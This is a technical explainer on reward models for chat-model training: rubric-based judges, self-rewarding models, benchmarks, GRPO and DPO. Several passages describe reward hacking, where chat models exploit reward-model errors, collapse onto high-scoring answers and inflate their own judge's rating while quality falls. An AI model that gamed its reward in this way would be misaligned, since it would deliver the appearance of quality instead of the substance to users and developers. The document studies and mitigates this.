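Instead of naming a principle for every prompt, a developer can have a model write a rubric, a short checklist of yes-or-no questions about the answers. Letting the reward model write its own rubrics avoids the added cost of getting them from people or larger models. Kawabata and Sugawara tested such self-written rubrics on 300 hard RM-Bench pairs, using GPT-5 to sort the rubrics into good and bad.

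| Rubric | Accuracy, Tulu3-8B-SFT | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Self-written, chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Self-written, good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Self-written, bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Some difference is unsurprising, because GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. But the table also shows that a reward model does worse with bad rubrics than with none, and that random ones barely help.

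Kawabata and Sugawara's method, C2, learns to tell good rubrics from bad ones using only ordinary preference pairs. For each pair, the starting model writes 16 rubrics, then judges the pair with and without each one. A rubric counts as helpful if it leads to the right verdict and raises the probability the model gives the preferred answer. It counts as misleading if it leads to the wrong verdict and lowers that probability. For example, if the model initially gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4, a rubric that raises this to 0.7 is helpful and one that lowers it to 0.2 is misleading. A rubric that raises it to 0.48 is neither, because the verdict is still wrong.

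The method keeps the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair. It uses them to train a rubric writer with DPO, treating the helpful rubric as the preferred output. It also trains a judge with GRPO, rewarding the judge for labelling the rubric correctly and for picking the right answer. In use, the judge follows a rubric if it labels that rubric helpful. Otherwise, it judges the pair again without a rubric.

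With C2, average accuracy across four benchmarks was 58.3% for Tulu3-8B-SFT, up from 55.0% with the reasoning baseline, and 78.5% for Qwen3-8B, up from 74.7%. C2 used about 2.5 times as many tokens (word fragments) as the baseline, but it stayed about two to three points ahead on RewardBench when the baseline was given the same token budget and used majority voting. Rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B helped Tulu3 far more than its own did, raising its average to 70.4%, but Qwen3-8B did just as well with its own.

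The better reward model also produced better chat models, at least according to the judges. Kawabata and Sugawara used each reward model to label 20,000 new pairs, then trained chat models on the labeled pairs with DPO. They report AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. For Tulu3, the rate was 25.0% with C2's labels and 19.0% with the baseline's. For Qwen3, it was 40.9% with C2's labels and 38.2% with the baseline's.

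A weakness of the whole design is that a rubric counts as "helpful" if it moves the judge towards the label, whatever its questions ask. If the preferred answers in the data are usually longer, a question about thoroughness may count as helpful because it rewards length. OpenAI's models both labelled UltraFeedback and judged the final chat models, so shared preferences could have raised the scores. But the baseline learnt from the same labels, so the difference between the two scores is more credible than either score alone.

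C2 is one of several attempts to train rubric writers and judges together. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes others that alternate between training the two. It also covers EvoRubrics, which trains the rubric writer alongside the chat model.

### The chat model as its own judge

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) argued that the chat model should also serve as the reward model. A separate reward model usually stays fixed while the chat model improves, and its quality depends on how many human labels the developer could afford. But a chat model can grade answers in writing, so training that improves the model may also improve its grading. The developer needs human labels only to start the process. The judge also changes along with the model's answers, which may ease the problem of stale labels.

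The objection is that the writer and the judge share their mistakes. If a chat model has learnt the wrong year for a treaty, it may write that year and then mark it as correct, and training will make the error more likely. (Self-preference between rival models is a different problem, since here every candidate answer comes from the same model.)

#### Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B and 3,200 human-written answers. They also needed examples of good grading, but had only people's rankings of answers, without written assessments. They therefore had a version of the model write assessments and kept the 1,630 whose scores matched the human rankings.

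In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of 5 three times. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO, unless their scores were equal. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 doubled over the two rounds, and the model also became better at matching human rankings. It did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, which fits the objection that self-grading can bring out what a model has already learnt but offers no obvious way to correct it.

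Yuan and colleagues also relied on judgments from outside their own model. They used human rankings at the start, and during training they used Claude 2, another company's model, to compare saved versions and decide when to stop.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to improve the model's judging as well as its answers. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each one 11 times. It then compared its own assessments of the answer whose grades varied most and picked the better ones. The model was trained with DPO on pairs of better and worse answers and, in the first two rounds, on pairs of assessments too. The judge tended to favour longer answers, so when scores were close, the method chose the shortest high-scoring answer and rejected the longest low-scoring one.

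| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Self-Rewarding, Llama 2 70B (raw) | Self-Rewarding with length rule, Llama-3-8B (length-controlled) | Meta-Rewarding, Llama-3-8B (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-judged training | 9.94% | 25.47% | 25.47% |
| Round 1 | 15.38% | 26.93% | 27.85% |
| Round 2 | 20.44% | 30.38% | 32.66% |
| Round 3 | – | 34.87% | 35.45% |
| Round 4 | – | 35.49% | 39.44% |

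The extra layer of judging led to a four-point advantage by the final round, but only 0.6 points a round earlier. With 805 test prompts, chance could move each figure by one or two points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The extra layer also added no new evidence about what people want. Apart from the length rule, Meta-Rewarding relied on grading examples from Yuan and colleagues to start the process, and GPT-4 judged the results.

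Other self-judging runs have stalled sooner. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports a run whose length-controlled win rate rose from 20.30% to 21.80%, then fell to 16.86% in the third round. That run reused the same prompts in every round, which may have contributed to the drop.

A model trained with DPO can also score its answers a second way, by how much training has raised each one's probability. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to make this score agree with the model's written grades. That should remove some contradictory training signals, but both scores come from the same weights, so they can both make the same mistake. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes self-critique as more reliable when developers filter out weak critiques, use different models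 as critics or add outside validation.

#### Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used self-judging to train Kimi K2, a large commercial model it released in 2025. Moonshot first trained K2 as a judge on public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, K2 wrote several answers to each open-ended prompt and compared them in pairs against written rubrics. Some rubrics covered general qualities such as clarity, and Moonshot's staff wrote others for particular kinds of request. One strict rule barred K2 from opening an answer with a compliment to the user, and another barred it from arguing for a better grade by explaining why the answer was good.

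To keep the judge tied to outside evidence, Moonshot continually updated it with results from tasks that a program could check, such as mathematics and coding, and expected the better judgement to carry over to subjective tasks. That is plausible for factual accuracy but less so for tone or concision, since NVIDIA's reasoning models did poorly on PrincipleBench. Moonshot also acknowledged that its rubrics could favour confident answers, because they discouraged hedging and rewarded a single clear recommendation. Checkable tasks would do little to correct this, because writing a proof or a program rarely involves expressing doubt about a matter of taste.

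*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further in merging the roles of writer and judge. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, stopped using scalar reward models on tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the model in training acts as a generative reward model and grades answers with the help of rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its writing and its judging. DeepSeek trained specialist models this way, then trained the final model to match the outputs of more than ten of them.

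DeepSeek uses a small, varied set of human annotations, which it considers enough because the model can generalise from them using its own reasoning. It describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but does not report in its account of the design how often the judge agrees with people.

When the same model writes and grades the answers, each training step can change how it grades as well as how it answers. Becoming more lenient towards every answer does little harm under GRPO, which DeepSeek used, because GRPO compares answers within a group and the extra points cancel. But if the model increasingly prefers one kind of answer, such as the more confident one, that preference still affects the comparison, and the reward rises just as it would if the answers were improving. A small set of human annotations will reveal the difference only if it includes pairs where the more confident answer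 is worse.

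## Choosing a reward model that will train well

By this point a developer may have several candidates, including its own scalar and generative models, earlier checkpoints of each, and a few models it could download. The surest way to choose would be to train a chat model with each candidate and ask people which result they prefer, but few developers can do that every time. They usually test the reward models on existing answers and hope that the scores predict how well each will work in training.

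### Tests on fixed answers

The simplest test uses preference pairs that the developer kept out of training. The reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. These pairs match the developer's prompts, annotators and instructions better than any public benchmark, but they also repeat the annotators' mistakes.

Accuracy on human preferences also levels off well below 100%, because people disagree. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 generative judges, from 4-billion-parameter models up to GPT-5. Their accuracy ranged only from 72.5% to 79.9% on HelpSteer3 pairs and from 60.4% to 69.8% on Chatbot Arena votes.

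Public benchmarks reduce the disagreement by using pairs in which one answer is demonstrably worse. The first, *RewardBench* from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), covers chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the worse answers contain a specific fault, such as a bug or a wrong fact. By late 2024 the top scores were so high that it was hard to tell good reward models apart.

Malik and colleagues made RewardBench 2 harder by giving the reward model four answers, only one of them right. Its 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users, test factuality, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth category, "ties", has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these questions, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer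 over another.

JudgeBench focuses on correctness. According to *FastGuide* (2026), each pair contains a correct answer and a plausible but subtly wrong one, both written by the same model, on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. A judge therefore gets little help from recognising a stronger model's style.

| Benchmark | Task | Chance | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pick the better of two answers | 50% | 94.1% (October 2024) |
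| RewardBench 2 | Pick the right answer from four, in most categories | 25% | 85.0% (June 2026) |
| JudgeBench | Pick the correct answer from two | 50% | 85.2% (June 2026) |

The two 2026 scores come from *Skill-RM* (2026), which describes a judge that can consult stored rubrics and run checking tools. With reference answers or other material specific to each question, this judge scored 86.0% on RewardBench 2. A rival system with a customised set-up scored 93.1% on JudgeBench. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary scalar model with 8 billion parameters, had scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2 a year earlier.

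A model's average score can hide a serious weakness. When RewardBench 2 launched, two thirds of the 21 leading models scored below 50% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. Lai and colleagues report accuracies of around 90% on RewardBench 2 because they test two answers at a time, and *RM-OPD* (2026) also splits each set of four answers into three comparisons. If its errors were independent, a model that gets 88% of these comparisons right would pick the right answer from four only 68% of the time (0.88³).

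### Do the scores predict training results?

Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations in 2024 to find out which test scores predict how well a reward model will train a chat model. They collected 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on answers from 20 chat models. They also gathered 32 attempts at each of 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. Four chat models supplied these attempts, and all 32 attempts at a given prompt came from the same model.

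They computed 12 metrics on these data. Some measured the reward model's accuracy on individual pairs, some compared its ranking of the 20 chat models with the voters' ranking, and others measured how well it picked a correct attempt from up to 32.

The researchers then chose nine popular reward models and trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used the scores to pick preference pairs for DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models and a few without this training, casting 12,190 votes in six days.

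The best of the nine, Athene-RM-70B, raised the chat model's rating from 1,178 to 1,216, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons with the original. Four others, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the largest of the nine, left the rating between 1,172 and 1,176, no better than before training.

Accuracy on individual human preferences predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.77. How well a reward model ranked the 20 chat models predicted almost nothing. This makes sense because DPO learns from single answers, and a reward model can misjudge many of those but still rank chat models correctly, as its errors average out over thousands of votes. Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories predicted the results slightly better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because the chat model can exploit any area where the reward model is poor.

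RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results. Frick and colleagues had picked high scorers on that benchmark, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about whether it can screen out bad reward models. With only nine models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true one from about 0.2 to 0.95. The best of many metrics will also tend to look better than it is.

Malik and colleagues ran a larger test with RewardBench 2. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to a prompt, their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. The scores predicted training results less well. The researchers used 17 reward models to train a chat model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The chat model initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to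 about 60, as long as they matched the chat model's base model and training prompts. Mismatched reward models produced worse results, some despite higher benchmark scores.

Part of the reason is that training changes what the chat model writes, while picking from 16 answers does not. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* adds that ordinary accuracy counts every error equally, although some do far more damage in training than others. Weighting errors by their likely harm usually improved predictions of how training would turn out, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

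Lai and colleagues compared two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. They used each judge to train Qwen3-8B under the same conditions, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The chat model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

The judges' written reasons offered a clue. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each preference and check whether the judge's reasons agreed with it. On HelpSteer3, the reasons didn't match for 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, against 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. For instance, a judge might correctly choose a comforting reply over a cold one, but because it has bullet points. The measure partly favors judges that reason like Gemini, which itself had the lowest mismatch rate at 5.6%. Still, reading a sample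 of a judge's reasons takes little effort and may reveal a problem that accuracy doesn't show.

### Preferences that change with the request

Most of these benchmarks assume that one answer is better for everybody. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then wrote a request for each answer that only that answer suited. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who asks for the precise legal meaning, while a long, casual explanation suits someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. For each request, the reward model had to pick the matching answer from the four.

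The most accurate of 24 reward models, Qwen3-235B prompted to rank all four answers at once, picked the right one 49.27% of the time, against 25% by chance. But its rankings were highly unstable. When Zhou and Li worded each request in three ways with the same meaning, it gave the same ranking for all three only 16.34% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller scalar model, was almost as accurate at 49.16% and gave the same ranking 57.95% of the time, so it looks like the safer choice for training.

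A reward model that often overlooks the style a user asked for could train a chat model to write in one style for everyone. Zhou and Li did not train any chat models to test this, and language models wrote all the requests and answers in their study. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which also tests reward models on differing preferences, compares its scores with training results and reports a closer match than other benchmarks do.

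### Reasoning judges in training

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) uses short stories to examine more closely why a reward model that judges well may work poorly for training.

To create a standard to measure against, the researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This reference judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers then used it to label more pairs of stories, and trained smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels.

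At each size, answer-only judges learnt to give just a verdict by imitating the labels, while reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict and were trained with GRPO. On held-out stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the answer-only judges did at every size.

The researchers then used the judges to train chat models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The training method was online DPO, in which the chat model keeps writing new pairs of stories and learns from the judge's verdicts on them. The researchers saved a set of stories every ten steps, and the reference judge later compared the sets to give each stage of training an Elo rating.

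| Chat model | Judge | Answer-only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Training with answer-only judges produced a better chat model than training with reasoning judges in seven of the eight settings, although only five of those leads are clearly above zero. The average lead across all eight settings was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Chat models trained with answer-only judges also declined less after their peak, falling an average of 60 points by the end of training, compared with 130 for those trained with reasoning judges.

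A judge's most accurate checkpoint does not always train the best chat model. In a separate experiment, a 4B reasoning judge agreed with the reference 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better chat model.

Larger judges generally produced higher-rated chat models, even when the judge was already larger than the chat model. A 4B chat model reached a peak rating of 1,488 with a 4B answer-only judge and 1,719 with a 14B one. Increasing the size of reasoning judges helped less consistently, and the 8B version slightly beat the 14B one. Across all settings, each doubling of judge size was associated with a gain of roughly 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges.

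A high rating did not guarantee varied writing. A 4B chat model trained with a 4B answer-only judge began 94% of its stories with the same line when its rating peaked. A judge that sees only two stories at a time can't detect that hundreds of others begin the same way, but a regular user would notice the repetition.

It is also unclear whether reasoning caused the difference, because the two kinds of judge learnt by different methods. GRPO rewarded only the final verdict, and the researchers suggest it may have taught reasoning that worked on human-written stories but not on the chat model's new ones, though they did not test this.

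The larger doubt is about the reference judge, which is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model and so may have similar biases to the answer-only judges. No person read the resulting stories. The researchers had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of chat model. It chose the answer-only side in 42 pairs, or 52.5% (95% interval 41.7% to 63.1%), which neither confirms the advantage nor rules it out.

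The study is therefore weak evidence that training with answer-only judges leads to stories people prefer, and it provides no direct evidence about factual or practical requests. It is stronger evidence against choosing a judge by accuracy alone, because the more accurate judges usually produced lower-rated chat models even though the same reference judge supplied both the accuracy labels and the final ratings.

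### Downloading or building

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained a chat model without collecting any new human labels. Amazon started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters. For the last of eight training stages, it used a downloaded reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which did best among the scalar models on RMGAP.

The last stage raised Rufus-Air's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Other abilities the team monitored barely changed. On creative writing, Rufus-Air still trailed the original developer's trained version of GLM-4.5-Air, which scored 60.3%. Chang and colleagues say they have not tried a reward model tuned for style.

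Downloading a reward model saved the cost of annotation, but the team still had to find prompts that the model could judge. With prompts from HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. Prompts with complex constraints were also unsuitable. This was somewhat predictable from RewardBench 2, where the reward model scored 78.4% overall but only 50.0% on precise instructions. The team settled on 75,815 prompts from the dataset that Bai and colleagues released in 2022, and added a penalty for long answers.

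The reward model came from the Qwen family and the chat model from GLM. Malik and colleagues got poor results from this kind of mismatch in their experiments. Rufus-Air improved anyway, so a mismatch doesn't always ruin training. But the team did not try a reward model built on GLM, which might have done better.

A downloaded reward model is therefore a reasonable choice for general helpfulness, especially in a short final stage. Building one makes more sense when the developer wants a particular style or expects users to give detailed instructions. As a middle course, Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own base model.

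A developer can also adapt an open model to its own labels. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge built from Gemma 4 26B-A4B that scores two answers for helpfulness and then picks one. In 78% of groups of attempts, the judge picked the same answer every time, so rewarding only the correct choice would have taught it nothing from those groups. The developer therefore also rewarded scores close to the labelled ones.

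### A selection procedure

Fixed tests can eliminate poor reward models but are unreliable for choosing among good ones. It is therefore sensible to make a shortlist with fixed tests, then choose from it with a short training run.

1. **Test on fresh pairs.** Have people label about 500 pairs of answers from the current chat model, and measure each candidate's accuracy overall and by type of request. With accuracy near 70%, chance moves each result by about two percentage points, so small differences should not eliminate anyone.
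2. **Look for weak areas.** Use RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench to find subjects that a candidate judges badly, then leave those prompts out of training or use another reward for them. Reword some requests to see whether the candidate's preferences change, and read its reasons if it gives any.
3. **Keep some variety on the shortlist.** Two to four candidates are enough, but they should include an earlier checkpoint and, where possible, a model built on the same base as the chat model.
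4. **Run a short trial.** Train the chat model with each candidate, using the same prompts and settings, and save versions along the way. A smaller stand-in for the chat model can mislead. In the story-writing study, chat models trained by a 4B reasoning judge peaked near the end of the run at 0.6B and 1.7B, but around step 320 at 4B and step 130 at 8B.
5. **Let people choose.** Ask people to compare the trained models' answers without knowing which is which. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, enough to detect a 55% win rate but not much less. Check coding and other skills separately, and read many answers together to catch repeated phrases.

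The reward during the trial cannot replace the human comparison. In one of the story-writing runs, the chat model's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. A trial that stopped at step 320 would have ended before this fall, so the developer needs to keep making outside comparisons during the full training run.

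## Training the chat model against the reward

After choosing a reward model, the developer trains the chat model to write answers that score well on it. Most methods also discourage the chat model from moving far from its starting point, because a reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on.

### The training objective

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective:

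$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x, y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \,\right]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the chat model π's answer, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for that answer. 𝔼 is the average over prompts and answers. The rest of the formula is the drift penalty, and the developer sets its weight, β. π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the chat model from before reinforcement learning, and the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from the copy's.

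If the chat model has become 20 times as likely as the frozen copy to write an answer, and β is 0.1, the penalty lowers that answer's reward by about 0.3, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Implementations usually add the reward once, at the end of the answer, and apply the penalty at each token.

Without the penalty, *From Approximation to Emergence* warns, the chat model can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring answers that exploit the reward model's errors. The size of β matters a great deal, as the exact solution to the objective shows:

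$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(*x*) only makes the probabilities add up to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another and β is 0.5, training to the optimum would multiply the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer by e², or about 7. With β at 0.1, it would multiply them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a one-point scoring error would almost always determine which of the two answers the model prefers.

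*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the drift penalty also slows training and may not improve the result. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks that a rule can check, but Ackermann and colleagues think dropping it is riskier when a reward model or judge supplies the score. They prefer to steer training away from places where a small change in the chat model causes a sharp change in reward. In their experiments, with a GPT model as the judge, this produced a higher win rate than the drift penalty. Their theory does not rule out that training could settle in a broad region where the reward is wrong throughout.

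### One GRPO step

An older algorithm, PPO, trains an extra model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt instead. Take four answers:

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | +0.25 | +1.41 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1.41 |

The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.177. Dividing the third column by the standard deviation gives the advantage. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gets ±1.22.) The training step then raises the probability of every token in A and lowers the probability of every token in D. B and C have no direct effect.

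A developer can take several training steps on the same batch of answers, but after the first step the chat model differs from the version that wrote them. The version of GRPO in *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) therefore limits each token's influence. With a limit of 20%, for example, a token in answer A stops contributing once it is 1.2 times as likely as when the model wrote it.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 would produce the same advantages as those in the table. A reward model with an odd scale can therefore still train the chat model well if it puts the answers in the right order. But GRPO also magnifies trivial or random differences between equally good answers.

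Rewards that barely vary can also slow training. Reflection derived an equation in which the average reward rises faster when rewards within a group are more spread out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that, after one constant was fitted to a single run, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the gains in 318 runs. The best score among several attempts before training, a simpler guide to the room for improvement, had a correlation of only 0.46.

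### When to use DPO or best-of-N selection

DPO starts from the same objective but needs no separate reward model. As *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) sets out, rearranging the exact solution expresses the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(*x*) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. With *y*<sub>w</sub> for the preferred answer and *y*<sub>l</sub> for the rejected one, the loss is

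$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected answer half as likely, the logarithms become 0.693 and −0.693. With β at 0.1, the bracket comes to 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626.

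DPO suits a developer that has good preference pairs and limited computing power. Reinforcement learning needs fresh answers for every update and several large models running at once, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes. DPO saves the most computation when each attempt requires a lot of it, as when a research agent takes a long series of actions. In *OffSeeker* (2026), developers training such an agent collected several attempts at each task, paired the two best with the two worst, and trained on about 21,000 pairs without running the agent again.

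A fixed set of preference pairs becomes less representative of the chat model's responses as the model changes. Online DPO avoids this problem but brings back some of the computation that using fixed pairs saves.

Best-of-N selection uses the reward without training the chat model. The model writes *N* answers to a request, and the user sees the one with the highest reward. This is a sensible choice for a developer that cannot retrain the model, has few requests to serve or wants to try out a reward model first. It also limits drift, since choosing the best of 16 answers cannot make any answer more than 16 times as likely as before. But the model must write all *N* answers for every request, and the method can only find answers that the model already writes occasionally.

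Reinforcement learning is usually worth its higher initial cost for a product with many users, if the reward model stays reliable on the new answers.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

GRPO needs a numerical reward for each answer, but many generative reward models only pick the better of two answers. One workaround is to have the reward model compare the new answer with a reference answer, then use the probability it assigns to "the new answer is better" as the reward.

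In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found two faults with using the reward model's verdict probabilities as the reward. When the reward model reasons first, its reasoning has usually settled the verdict before it writes it, so the probabilities move close to 0 or 1. The probabilities also measure confidence rather than quality, so a 99% probability that one answer is slightly better gives almost the maximum reward.

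The alternative is to count wins. An answer that beats six of the seven others in its group gets a reward of 6, and one that beats two gets 2. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a version of this as a baseline, using each answer's win rate over all the pairs in its group. Comparing every pair soon becomes expensive, so researchers have tried several shortcuts:

| Method | Comparisons for a group of eight |
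|---|---|
| Every pair | 28 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 21 |
| Each answer with its neighbour, in a circle | 8 |
| Each answer with seven anchor responses | 56 |
| Each answer with one anchor response | 8 |

*RankBuffer* (2026) gives the counts for the tournaments and the seven anchors.

NVIDIA compared answers in a circle when it trained Nemotron 3 Nano. The chat model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a generative reward model compared the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on, ending with the last and the first. This took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair, and NVIDIA ran each in both orders. In each comparison, the reward model scored both answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and ranked the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. An answer's reward was the average of its scores against its two neighbours.

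The ranking mattered only when the two helpfulness scores were equal. If both answers got 4 and the reward model ranked the pair 2, meaning the first was clearly better, the scores became 5.5 and 2.5. Tied answers could therefore end up further apart than answers scored 4 and 3.

In a circle, each answer is compared only with its two neighbours, so an answer between two weak ones may look better than it is. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a paper on a later model, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to comparing every pair of answers to a prompt to get a better signal. With 16 answers to each of 128 prompts, this requires 15,360 comparisons per training step.

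Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested win counts both within the group and against a small set of anchor responses written by a fixed model. They trained their reward models on HelpSteer3 and used them to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 open-ended prompts. These are the results with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a chat model that reasons before answering:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
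|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.4% | 6.4% |
| DPO on human preference pairs | 29.8% | 7.0% |
| GRPO, scalar reward model | 33.2% | 7.4% |
| GRPO, verdict probability | 35.8% | 7.8% |
| GRPO, wins within the group | 38.7% | 9.0% |
| GRPO, wins over anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% |
| GRPO, wins over anchors, eight votes each | 41.3% | 11.2% |

The headline result, a rise from 35.8% to 41.3%, includes the effect of asking for each verdict eight times and taking the majority. Counting wins accounts for 3.6 of the 5.5 points. On AlpacaEval 2, the advantage of anchors over comparisons within the group is too small to distinguish from chance. Language models judged both benchmarks, so the table doesn't show how much of any gain people would notice.

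DPO did poorly here, but it used a fixed set of other models' answers, while GRPO used the chat model's own. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well online DPO would work.

Verdicts can also form loops, as people's preferences can. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected several votes on comparisons within the group, they resolved these loops by overruling the verdicts with the least support. More votes and more anchors both helped, with diminishing returns, but performance levelled off or dipped at 256 anchors, perhaps because many of them were similar.

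Comparing answers within a group always produces winners, even if all the answers are equally bad and the verdicts are nearly random, in which case GRPO would reinforce noise. When answers are compared with anchors instead, all of them may win or all may lose, and GRPO then gets no training signal from that prompt. Anchors therefore have to suit the chat model's ability, which changes during training.

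### Beam's reward

Reflection compared each of Beam's answers with a single anchor response. Its generative reward model judged each pair on the nine attributes that human annotators had used, then rated the answer on five levels from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. With five levels, a single comparison can distinguish a narrow win from a clear one. Reflection mapped these levels onto a scale from 0 to 1. If they are evenly spaced, the reward model favoured one of the four answers in the GRPO example over the anchor, rated two equal to it, and disfavoured one.

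For each prompt, Reflection fixed whether Beam's answer or the anchor came first. If the reward model shifts its verdict one level towards the first answer, and Beam's answer always comes first, the rewards in the example rise from 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 to 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The average also rises by 0.25, so the advantages are unchanged. If Reflection had put the anchor first for A but not for D, both would have scored 0.5, and training would not have favoured A over D.

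This cancels a bias only if the bias shifts every verdict by the same amount. An upward bias can't raise a reward that is already at the top of the scale, so true rewards of 1 and 0.75 would both become 1. The average reward on each prompt also stays too high or too low, which would distort a win rate.

Reflection set the difficulty of the task by choosing which model wrote the anchors. With easy anchors, Beam won nearly every comparison from the start, and by the end of training, anchors from mid-sized models had also become too easy. To choose the final anchors, Reflection had several models answer each prompt, went through the answers in a fixed order of priority, and kept the first one that passed checks on its factual claims and on whether it was up to date. Reflection dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no answer passed.

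Reflection's report also explains why the company rejected two other kinds of reward:

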